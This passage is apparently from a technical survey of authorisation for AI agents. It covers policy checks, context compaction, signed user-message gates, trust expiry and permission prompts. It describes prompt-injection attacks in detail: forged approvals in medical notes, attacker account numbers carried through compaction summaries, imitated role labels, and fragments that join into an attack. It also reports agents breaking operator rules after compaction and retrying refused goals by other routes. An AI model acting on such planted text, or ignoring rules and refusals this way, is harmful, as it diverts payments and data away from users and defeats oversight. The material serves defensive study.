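Making tokens single-use doesn't guarantee that the action happens only once. If an agent sends a $500 payment and the confirmation gets lost, it may request a new token and pay again. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents unclear results like this in 10,152 runs, and the agents requested the same action again in 39.8% of them. The rate was highest, at 58%, when the confirmation was lost. They propose keeping a lasting record of what the user approved and how often it may happen. Every new token draws on that record, and the receiving service must recognise a retry as the same payment.

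| Problem | Signed single-use token | Separate policy check |
|---|---|---|
| Forger without the key | Blocks it | Blocks it if the policy forbids the action |
| Forger with the key, or a misled validator that can sign | No help | Blocks it if the policy forbids the action |
| Old token used for another task | Blocks it | Blocks it if the policy forbids the action |
| New token for a payment already made | No help without a lasting record | No help unless the policy tracks past payments |
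| Permitted action with harmful details | No help if the details match the token | No help unless the policy covers those details |

### How far a written policy scales

The policy in the four-agent experiment had to cover 13 types of action. A real workplace needs many more rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes an earlier project with 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. That project's researchers had turned only 23 of them into code by hand.

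Mondl and colleagues had a language model write the policy instead, with automatic checks on its output. This policy covered more of the 88 rules but was extremely strict. Across three versions of the agent doing ordinary tasks, it blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. Many of those blocks may have been correct under the rules, but the study measured coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job. An agent that can hardly ever update a record isn't much use to a hospital, and Mondl and colleagues warn that developers turn off overly strict policies.

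Models can also write rules that are too loose. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a model to translate 372 access rules into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the translations passed all their tests. Breaking the job into steps and checking each one raised this to 50.3%. A typical mistake turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, which makes the policy itself a record that grants too much access. The code still runs without errors, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the wrong nurse opens a file.

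A well-written policy need not block much legitimate work. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the policy check refused none of 54 legitimate tasks. Six still failed because the policy allowed writes to locations that the sandbox blocked. Someone has to keep the write permissions in the policy and the sandbox consistent as the system changes.

For now, a hand-written policy seems practical for a short list of dangerous actions, such as payments and deletions. Covering everything an agent might do takes either a lot of work or generated rules that people still have to review.

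### Whether the tests fail together

In the four-agent pipeline, the token test confirms only that an approval is genuine. It passes on any mistake the validator made, so it isn't a separate layer of review. Only the validator and the policy program examine the action itself.

Fixed rules and a language-model judge should complement each other fairly well. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran five checks on 560 agent actions that should be blocked. Two of the language models used as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

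Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge count as about 2.1. Adding a second model to check the first therefore helps much less than adding a rule program. Using models from different companies hardly helped.

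The data can't prove that the rules and the judges are independent, and no attacker was adapting to them. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud systems, a domain they weren't written for. If poisoned memory makes the validator approve everything, the policy is the only check left, and one with gaps that large would let about half the attacks through.

A policy program may also rely on its own trust records. Xu and colleagues tested an authorization check that made no unsafe decisions in 9,584 cases when its information was correct. When they falsely labelled actions that change things as "read-only", 97% of the cases became unsafe. When they labelled outside content as coming from the user, 94% did. In MCP, the server's operator writes the "read-only" label, so a policy that trusts it may be basing its decision partly on information from an attacker.

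### Layered defences in a healthcare workflow

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) measured layered defences in an application that writes medical reports from synthetic patient records. The original design gave one agent every tool and all the data. The new design split the work among four agents, listed the tools each could call, and screened report requests for prompt injection.

Kearns planted instructions in the text fields of a patient's record or in notes attached to reference X-rays, and ran each of the 40 attacks once against five small models in both designs. The new design cut the attack success rate from 42% to 25% for the text fields and from 31% to 10% for the X-ray notes. The table groups the same attacks by their aim.

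| Aim of the attack | Trials per design | Successes, original design | Successes, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a text field | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the diagnosis through an X-ray note | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The tool attacks follow the same pattern as the misled validator. In six of the seven that the new design stopped, the model still tried to make the call, and the list of permitted tools blocked it. Tool restrictions could not block attacks on the diagnosis, because writing a diagnosis is the report agent's job and these attacks needed no forbidden tool.

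Forged approvals were among the most persistent attacks. One X-ray note contained a false claim that radiology had verified an override, along with an invented ticket number. It worked on four of the five models in the new design. Two false physician's notes that dictated a Covid-19 probability passed the screening and worked on every model in both designs.

It is hard to tell which layers helped. The new design stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded against the old one. The screening accounts for at most six of these and the tool list for another six. Kearns can't attribute the other 31 to any particular control, because the study compared the two designs only as a whole. Five attacks succeeded only against the new design, perhaps by chance, since each ran only once.

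The extra controls didn't make the application less useful. Across 400 reports per design, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, and the screening rejected no legitimate requests. The main drawback was that typical reports took 5 to 72 seconds longer.

Kearns suggests using ordinary code instead of the language model to enter the diagnosis, though nobody has tested this yet. The application already runs a separate image classifier on each X-ray, and the code could copy the classifier's result into the finished report, overwriting whatever the model wrote. A forged note could then no longer change the copied result, but it might still affect the surrounding text.

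## Context summaries mistaken for the user's words

A policy program can ignore claims from agents and documents, but it still needs to determine what the user wants. Some programs infer this from the user's request. In a long session, however, the agent's software may replace that request with a model's summary. The policy then relies on the summary as a trust record of what the user asked for, and an attacker can influence the summary's contents.

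### How compaction works

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. An agent that works for hours fills the window with requests, replies and tool results. *Context compaction* shortens this history so that the agent can continue. Usually a model summarises the older part of the conversation, and the software replaces that part with the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model unless the agent looks it up again.

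Compaction often starts automatically when the conversation reaches a set length. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, shortening the history also helps because a model's answers get worse as a conversation grows. The timing seems to matter little for ordinary work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) moved the trigger between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for two models with very large context windows and found no meaningful change in task performance. But counting finished tasks doesn't measure whether the summary correctly recorded who said what.

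The software normally records where each message came from with a *role* label, such as user, assistant or tool. If a tool returns a web page that contains instructions, the tool label is evidence that the user didn't write them. A summary mixes material from all these sources, but the software has to give the whole text one label. Claude Code labels it as a user message, and so does Codex when it compacts the conversation on the user's machine.

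### Authorisers that start from the request

A *request-derived authoriser* uses the user's request to decide what an agent may do, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. A language model reads the request and the list of available tools, then writes a policy, a set of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what details. If the user asks for a payment to a landlord, the policy might allow one payment tool and only the landlord's account number. Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

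An agent sometimes learns halfway through a task that it needs more access, so Progent lets a model propose policy changes. Progent then compares the old and new rules mathematically. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any permissions needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of everyday office and banking tasks with planted attacks. The first policy, without later changes, cut the share to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues assumed that an attacker can plant text in emails and documents but can't change the user's request.

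### A refused payment becomes a permitted one

That assumption can fail after compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a banking agent. A user asks how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains planted text telling the agent to pay the attacker. Progent refuses the transfer, because a question about spending doesn't call for any payment.

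Later the session grows too long, and the software compacts it into a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. A model wrote the summary, but it is mislabeled as the user's text, so Progent treats it as the user's latest message. Progent writes a new policy that allows exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account, and then enforces that policy correctly.

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and the summary took the place of the latest user message every time. These recordings confirm that live products behave this way, but the large total adds little evidence because the programs' code fixes the placement and the researchers set Codex to compact after only 15,000 tokens. The code of eight other agent programs, including Gemini CLI and Goose, also inserts the summary as a user message.

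To check that the placement was the cause, the researchers ran a set of banking attacks and then had the user ask the agent only to continue. With the summary in the user's place, the new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 runs. When they labelled the same summaries as tool results, it did so in none of 28 runs. In a larger comparison, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it, so Progent provided almost no protection. Those runs used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, as the agent and to write the summaries.

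### A new policy for each request

Progent normally writes its policy once per session, so a later summary can't replace it. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request instead. They compared the two approaches in 60 sessions in which the user asked for two tasks in turn, with no attack and no compaction. The agent completed the second task in 7 sessions (12%) when the policy was fixed at the first request, and in 41 (68%) when each request got a new policy.

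The results therefore describe a modified Progent. The change is reasonable because few people would keep using an agent that fails at most tasks after the first, and the reviewers built into current coding agents also check each action against the user's messages. Progent's approval rule covers changes to an existing policy, so it appears not to apply to a new one. Extending the rule to new requests would probably trigger an approval prompt at the start of nearly every task.

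### When the user has named the payee

Fei and colleagues also tested whether stating the right account number avoids the problem. The user gives the landlord's account and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which contains a different account. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. Two fairly recent models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, wrote the summaries, and either GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 wrote the policy.

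The table counts the policies that would have let the agent pay the attacker.

| What the notice contained | Policy from the summary, by GPT-4o | Policy from the summary, by GPT-5.5 | Policy from the user's own words, by either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of account | 137 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| Only an account number | 153 of 160 | 121 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| An instruction to the agent | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 40 |

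For the two notices that contained only data, the policies GPT-4o wrote from the summaries allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases. With the same summaries, GPT-5.5's policies allowed it in 59%, so a better policy writer helps, but that rate is still far too high for payments. When GPT-5.4 mini acted on 80 of these cases, it paid the attacker in 33.

The same summary may mislead a second check. AlignmentCheck, part of a set of agent safeguards called LlamaFirewall, checks whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. Before compaction, it flagged the attacker's transfer in 38 of 40 cases. With a summary in place of the request, it allowed the transfer in 42 of 180 cases where the summary kept the attacker's account, and in 8 of 162 where it didn't. An operator who ran AlignmentCheck alongside Progent would have two layers that rely on the same summary.

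### Why summaries flag instructions but not data

Planted instructions did badly in the rent test because the summaries nearly always contained a warning about them. In a wider test on three kinds of task, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account or address in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it, using words such as "suspicious" or "untrusted".

The policy names the attacker's account or address less often when the summary contains one of these warnings. Among summaries from the prompts that real products use, it did so in 7 of 230 cases with a warning and 349 of 536 without one. Summaries with warnings may differ in other ways, so Fei and colleagues also inserted one warning sentence into summaries and changed nothing else. The share of policies naming the attacker fell from 61% to 39%.

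An instruction to an AI agent stands out in a landlord's notice because landlords have no reason to write one, but they often have a reason to state an account number. The summaries in the rent test flagged only 30 of 319 notices that contained plain data. A model that flagged every account number would mostly flag honest ones. Detectors miss false facts planted in an agent's long-term memory for much the same reason.

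The same difference appeared in live sessions of Claude Code. When the planted text was an instruction, 16 of the 17 summaries that kept the account number flagged it, and no policy included it. When the notice only gave an account for the rent, every summary that kept the number presented it as ordinary information. The resulting policy would have let the agent send the rent to that account in four of five sessions.

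Removing account numbers from summaries isn't a good solution either. A policy writer who never saw an account can't name it, but may leave the recipient unrestricted, which allows a payment to anyone. Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that had dropped the attacker's account, 78 would still have allowed the attacker's transfer. In 80 tests of banking and office policies with this kind of gap, the agent reread the planted text and carried out the attacker's action 26 times.

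### The text-only bound

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any authoriser can do if it has only the text to go on. Suppose a notice may come from either the landlord or an attacker, and nothing outside the text shows which. Let p_L be the probability that the authoriser admits a payment to the account in the notice when the landlord wrote it, and p_A the probability when the attacker did. Then:

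p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the authoriser reads in the two cases. TV is the *total variation distance* between them, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In words, an authoriser can favour genuine notices over forged ones only to the extent that their texts differ.

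For example, suppose that 90% of genuine notices include a tenancy reference, 80% of forged ones do, and the notices are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.1. An authoriser that accepts only notices with a reference admits 90% of the genuine ones and 80% of the forgeries, and no other rule can achieve a wider gap. If attackers start including the reference as often as landlords do, the distance falls to zero, and any authoriser that admits 90% of genuine notices will also admit 90% of forged ones. A more capable model would do no better, because the text contains no further evidence.

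Planted instructions are different because honest notices almost never contain them. The distance can be close to 1, so a summariser or detector can work well.

The bound limits only the difference between the two rates, so an authoriser could satisfy it by refusing both kinds of notice. Refusing both would have been correct in the rent test, where the user had already given the account. The theorem therefore doesn't make the 91% and 59% unavoidable. A summary that clearly separated the user's statements from those in the notice might have prevented many of those errors. But the authoriser would still depend on a model to attribute every statement correctly when summarising text partly written by an attacker.

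### Forged labels, joined fragments and lost rules

Attribution can also go wrong before the summariser starts. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined how nine coding agents pass a conversation to the model that summarises it. Five of them turn it into one block of plain text, with the role labels written as ordinary words. An attacker's document can imitate such a label to make a false approval look like something the user typed. The summaries attributed the false approval to the user in 87% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent. This never happened in the four agents that keep the roles as separate data.

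Codex and Gemini CLI are among those four, but both label the finished summary as a user message. An agent can therefore distinguish the roles correctly in the summariser's input and still lose that distinction in the output.

In a small test, a false approval in the summary worked as well as a real one. With either, the agent ran the attacker's command in all five shorter sessions and two of five long ones. Dabirsiaghi then tried comparing each statement that a summary attributed to the user with the user's actual messages. This caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate statements. This check requires a readable summary, but the one that OpenAI's *Compaction* describes is encrypted and not meant for people to interpret. A simpler fix for the five agents is to alter any imitation labels before building the block of text.

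A detector that scans documents before compaction may also miss an attack that forms during compaction. *Safe to Check, Unsafe to Use* (Liu, Zhang and She, 2026) presents one called Relink, which Fei and colleagues describe as starting with harmless fragments that become an attack only when compression joins them. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Dabirsiaghi treats the measured rates as minimums partly because they exclude such attacks.

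Compaction can also remove a restriction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran 1,323 episodes on seven models and found that compaction raised the rate at which agents broke their operators' rules from 0% to 30%. Agents never broke a rule that survived in the summary but broke 38% of those that didn't. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that users' own conditions can disappear in the same way, including steps they wanted the agent to verify first. Copying the rules unchanged into the new context brought violations back to zero in Chen's main tests and took about 47 tokens, though Chen also reports cases where it fails.

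### Carrying the user's messages across unchanged

Fei and colleagues apply a similar remedy to the authoriser. The agent still reads the summary, so it can continue its work, but Progent receives only the user's actual messages. They call the software that enforces this a *witnessed-request gate*.

When a user's message arrives, the software signs it with a secret key that the agent can't read. The resulting code covers the message's text, session and sequence number. At compaction, a trusted program copies each message with its code and computes another code over the full ordered list. Before Progent writes a policy, the gate checks all the codes and compares the number of messages in the list with the number that arrived. If a code is invalid or the counts differ, the gate gives the agent a policy that permits no tool calls.

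Suppose a customer asks the agent to pay Maria $500 and then cancels the payment. Without a code for each message, an attacker could insert a new message with a different account. Without a code for the list, the attacker could swap the two messages so that the order to pay came last. Without the count, the attacker could leave out the cancellation, and the authoriser would never find out about it.

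An attacker who can tamper with these records can stop the agent from working but can't choose what it may do. The proof assumes the keys stay secret and the software correctly identifies the user's messages when they arrive. It also counts anything the user pastes into a message as the user's own words, so if an employee pasted in a forged invoice, the invoice's account number would get a valid code.

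### What the gate stopped

Fei and colleagues re-ran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes with different inputs for Progent and the agent.

| What Progent read | What the agent read | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| The latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
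| All user messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| All user messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| The original request, with no compaction | The full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

No attack got through the gate while the agent was reading a summary. With only 40 episodes, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The gate doesn't seem to have caused the drop in completed tasks, because an agent that read the user's messages instead of a summary completed 26.

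Without a gate, labelling the summary as a tool result did almost as well in this test. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps its summaries separate from the current request in a similar way. But the authoriser then receives only the latest message, which may leave out something important. In the rent test, the user asked for a payment in the latest message without naming an account, and every policy based on that message alone did not restrict who could be paid. The gate also supplied the earlier message containing the landlord's account, and its policies blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

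Anthropic lets developers keep the most recent turns word for word when they compact a conversation. This would help if the user had named the payee recently, but not if the account number was in an older message that the software had summarised.

The researchers also attacked the gate in eight ways, including replaying, reordering and deleting messages. In all 608 trials, it released either exactly the user's messages or nothing. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request. However, all of this testing used replayed sessions, and nobody has yet built the gate into a commercial agent.

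OpenAI has made a simpler change to Codex. OpenAI says Codex can send risky actions to a separate reviewing agent, which considers the user's intent and the likely effects. Since 15 October 2026, the reviewer has received compaction summaries labelled as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary to list a payment to the attacker as a pending request from the user. The version before the change approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the later version approved none.

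When the researchers built their own filter based on OpenAI's rule, it gave Progent the same text as the gate in all 40 episodes. The filter was weaker than the gate when the conversation passed through a file that the agent could edit, such as a saved session. An attacker who had misled the agent could make it write old or altered messages into the file, and the filter accepted them. A company that keeps users' messages where the agent can't write to them doesn't need the secret codes.

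### Details left to a document

The gate protects only what the user says. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the landlord's notice gives, the user's messages contain no account number to protect. In tests of this kind, policies based on the user's own words admitted the attacker's account in none of 80 cases with GPT-4o and 8 of 80 with GPT-5.5. Those rates are low, but under the text-only bound, a policy that refuses a well-forged notice must refuse a similar genuine one just as often, so the user would have to approve many legitimate payments by hand.

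To do better, the authoriser needs evidence of who wrote the document. Fei and colleagues suggest that tools sign their output, and the gate can already accept text from tools that the developer trusts. But the developer has to decide whether to trust each field separately, because a bank's tool may return an amount from the bank's own records next to a description that the sender typed. If the developer marked the whole result as trusted, the planted text in the March transactions would get a valid code and reach Progent along with the user's words.

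## How long trust should last and what it should cover

A witnessed-request gate can prove that a user approved a payment to a landlord, but it can't determine whether that approval should still count six months later, when the flat may have a new owner. An agent's designer has to choose how long each trust record lasts and which actions it covers. A shorter lifetime limits the harm from a stale record but requires more checks, so the best choice depends on how burdensome each check is and how much harm it prevents.

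### A formula for expiry

Suppose a company stores a supplier's bank details as approved and checks them again every T days. Each check costs c, so checking costs c/T a day. The details go bad at an average rate of μ per day, for example because the supplier closes the account. Each day that the company relies on bad details without knowing it costs h. If the details are equally likely to go bad at any moment between checks, the problem lasts T/2 days on average before a check finds it. The total is:

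daily cost = c/T + hμT/2

A longer lifetime reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−c/T² + hμ/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(hμ))

If a check costs $1, the details go bad about once in 1,000 days (μ = 0.001) and exposure costs $20 a day, the best lifetime is 10 days. Checking and exposure then each cost 10 cents a day. If exposure costs 100 times as much, the best lifetime falls to one day.

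Because of the square root, 100 times the harm justifies only ten times as many checks. Few companies know μ, but a rough estimate is good enough. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of four, the lifetime will be twice or half as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

### Attackers and missed changes

The formula assumes that records go bad at random moments, but an attacker can choose the moment. Someone who changes the bank details just after a check has the full T days to exploit the change, twice the average for random timing. The best lifetime in the first example then falls from 10 days to about 7, but switching to it only reduces the daily cost from 30 cents to 28.

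An attacker who can strike after every check is worse still, because the company is always exposed and loses h every day, whatever lifetime it chooses. The same problem arises when an attacker poisons a cache again each time it expires.

The formula also assumes that every check finds the problem. A check that misses it renews the bad record for another T days. If each check has an independent chance d of noticing, then:

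mean exposure = T × (1/d − 1/2)

If trust lasts 10 days, the mean exposure is 5 days with a perfect check and 69 days with a human checker who notices 13.6% of problems, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers noticed dangerous commands.

Checking more often can make people less careful. Suppose a company cuts the lifetime of its trust records from 10 days to 2.8, and its reviewers' detection rate falls from 17% to 5%, as the testers' did over a long session. The mean exposure stays at 54 days, but the company pays for 3.6 times as many checks.

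These numbers are only illustrative, because the testers reviewed commands in a single session rather than saved approvals over several weeks. The real exposure could easily be longer, since a person who has approved something once will probably approve it again.

### Changes within seconds

Even a few seconds can be too long to trust an earlier check. Agents often read something in one step and act on it in the next, assuming that it hasn't changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies this time-of-check to time-of-use gap with TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 everyday tasks. In 56 of them, something the agent reads could change before the agent acts on it.

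The first of three defences used a model to rewrite the user's request to discourage plans that check early and act late, but this reduced the number of risky plans only from 55 to 53. The second, a monitor for risky pairs of tool calls, caught only 14% of the risky sequences in the agent's own plans. The third merged each risky pair into a single tool, which removed the agent's reasoning step between the two calls.

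With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of runs with a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs out of 66. The paper doesn't explain why most plans were risky but only 12% of runs were flawed, so the improvement is hard to interpret. The tests used GPT-4o, and newer models may plan differently, but every model takes some time between steps.

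The gap is wider for agents that use a web browser, because a model typically takes 5 to 15 seconds to choose each action while the page keeps changing. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. In one case, the user asks for a ticket costing no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, the price rises to $700 while the model is deciding, and the agent buys the ticket anyway. In another, an advertisement appears over a link just before the agent clicks.

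All ten agents failed when prices or other data changed, and when a code expired before they could enter it. Three avoided the misplaced clicks because they selected an element of the page, such as a particular link, while the other seven clicked on a position on the screen. Binding a click to an element doesn't help with the ticket, because the "buy" button is still the right button after the price has changed.

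The researchers' defence logs every relevant change to the page while the model is deciding. Just before the agent acts, the software looks at the log and, if the page has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested this on one agent that had failed all 14 cases, running each case ten times, with no failures. Telling the agent to watch for page updates made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds.

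The formula supports this approach. When a check uses almost no resources, the best lifetime is close to zero, which means checking before every action. But many pages load new advertisements every few seconds, and each one could trigger an alert that stops the agent. The main evaluation didn't measure how often this would happen.

To close the gap completely, the agent has to send its condition along with its action. Jiang and colleagues suggest a browser feature that would carry out a click only if the relevant part of the page still matched what the agent had seen. A shop could similarly accept an order only if the price is at most $600, checking the price as it takes the payment. Either method needs whoever runs the browser or the shop to cooperate.

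### Leases, macaroons and Zanzibar

Engineers faced similar problems before agents existed. In 1989 the computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed *leases* for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy for a fixed term. During that term, the server must get the computer's approval before changing the file. If the computer doesn't respond, the server waits until the lease expires to make the change.

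A lease combines revocation with expiry. Suppose a company's approval service lets each agent make payments for ten minutes at a time and renews the permission automatically. If an administrator withdraws the permission, the service notifies the agents at once, and any agent it can't reach loses the permission within ten minutes. An attacker who blocks the message therefore gains ten minutes at most. By contrast, a thief who blocked a browser's OCSP query could keep using a revoked certificate until it expired. However, every agent stops making payments if the approval service is down for more than ten minutes.

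A lease also can't undo what an agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have used its permission to create another credential or start a long-running job, either of which can outlast the original permission. The service would have to track those too.

Macaroons, which a team of mostly Google researchers described in 2014, deal with scope. A *macaroon* is an access token to which any holder can add conditions, but from which nobody can remove them. It relies on a function called HMAC, which computes a short code from a secret and a piece of text. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the secret. Each new condition uses the previous code as its secret:

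s₀ = HMAC(service's key, token's name)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first condition)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second condition)

The token contains its name, the conditions and only the latest code. The service knows the original key, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with that code. A holder who has s₂ but not s₁ can't produce a valid token that omits the second condition.

In the accounts office, an agent might hold a token for the accounting system and need help from a second agent. Before sharing the token, it could add the conditions "only this supplier", "at most $500" and "before 5 p.m. today". The second agent could add more conditions but couldn't remove any. A condition can also depend on something the service checks when the token is used, such as the current price of a ticket, so the agent doesn't have to rely on a price it read earlier.

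Macaroons don't help anyone choose the right conditions. *PAuth*, a more recent design for agents, derives them from the user's request. It authorises a specific operation, such as sending $100 to Bob, instead of money transfers in general. This narrow scope is safe only if the software interprets the request correctly, which Progent failed to do when it read a compaction summary.

Zanzibar, a system Google described in 2019, stores the access lists for services such as Google Drive and YouTube and deals with outdated permissions. Google keeps copies of the lists around the world to make checks fast, but a copy may be slightly out of date. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and a colleague then adds confidential text. If Zanzibar checks a copy that still lists Bob, he can read the new text.

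To prevent this, Zanzibar issues a timestamped marker when someone saves new content, and the service stores the marker with the content. When someone later asks to read the content, Zanzibar must use an access list at least as recent as the marker. If the text hasn't changed, Zanzibar can safely use a slightly out-of-date list, because Bob was allowed to read that text at the time.

An agent could apply the same rule to its tools. If a user approved a tool on Monday and its definition changed on Wednesday, the approval is older than the definition and shouldn't count. If the definition never changes, the approval could last for years. Checking a content fingerprint achieves much the same result. Both methods depend on detecting the change. Google can do this easily because it runs the services that store the documents, but an agent's software can't see when the operator of a remote MCP server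 changes the code behind a tool.

### Ending permission with the task

Expiry dates often don't suit permissions that an agent needs for only one job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may still be valid after the task ends, or may expire partway through. In a long task, an action that was justified at the first step may no longer be justified at the fiftieth.

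*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that ends each temporary permission when the reason for it ends. In one example, a coding agent adding a timeout setting to a project starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it needs a second source file, it asks PORTICO, which checks the request against a written contract for the task and grants access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws that access. The agent may still remember the file's name, but it can't open the file again without a new grant.

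The study compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, and the other version allowed all ten. That result was close to guaranteed, since PORTICO was built to block such attempts. The task results are more informative: both versions completed the same tasks, so withdrawing permissions early did no harm in this small test.

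PORTICO needs a contract that specifies which files the agent may request and which event ends each subtask. In programming, passing tests clearly signal that a subtask is finished. If an employee asks an agent to "keep an eye on late invoices", no event marks the end of the job, so the permission needs a time limit instead.

### How people respond to repeated prompts

If a person has to do the checking, each prompt takes some of their time and reduces their attention to later prompts. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article, doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The fall in the testers' detection rate over a session is better evidence of habituation. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so differences between the testers may explain part of the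 fall.

According to the same article, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Users pay more attention when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they noticed a danger, but they evidently read it first. However, approving a plan allows many actions with one decision.

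*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script doesn't show what the script will do. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

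*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based partly on interviews with software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from tiredness or a deadline. Some designers would like agents to learn from past approvals and stop asking about actions that a user always accepts, but an agent that treated repeated approval as growing trust would create an over-broad record. Refusals can be too narrow. One interviewee refused several requests, meaning to rule out the goal, but each refusal covered only one way of reaching it, and the agent kept trying others.

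Automated review avoids much of this fatigue. In the experiment with paid testers, Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. At 89% detection and a 10-day trust lifetime, mean exposure would be about 6 days, compared with 69 days for the testers. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the classifier did worse on commands from real sessions, where a user's earlier consent often misled it.

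### Choosing when to check again

A system can recheck a trust record when the thing it covers changes, when a timer runs out, or when an action could do serious harm. The table compares these triggers.

| Trigger | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A change | Local files, tool definitions and bank details | Misses changes that the software can't see |
| A timer | Stolen keys, sold domains and forgotten permissions | Leaves a gap before each check, which an attacker can exploit |
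| Possible harm | Large payments, deletions and publishing data | Misses harm from many small actions |

Checking settings whenever they change is the best option where the software can detect the change. If a project's agent settings change four times a year, this takes four checks, and each happens before the new settings can run. Checking every ten days would take about 36 checks a year and still leave new settings unchecked for an average of five days.

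For a serious action, the software can compare the cost of a check with the loss that the check might prevent. Let q be the chance that the record has gone bad, d the chance that a check notices, and H the loss from acting on a bad record. A check is worthwhile if:

q × d × H > c

With the earlier value of μ, a record that is ten days old has about a 1% chance of having gone bad. If a check costs $1 and always works, it is worthwhile for any payment above $100. If the check is a reviewer who notices only 13.6% of problems, the threshold rises to about $735. A company that relies on tired reviewers should ask them about fewer, larger payments and find a better check for the rest.

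By this comparison, actions that nobody can reverse also deserve extra care, because H is then the full loss. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could undo an action and, if not, include stronger warnings or an additional confirmation.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of permission prompts. Always allowing an action saves the most effort but widens what the agent may do without the user noticing. Approving everything inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Matching scrutiny to risk is the only approach that could provide both few prompts and good security, but the paper found no product that used it. Claude Code's auto mode now seems to come close, since its classifier mainly checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive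 or aimed outside the user's environment.

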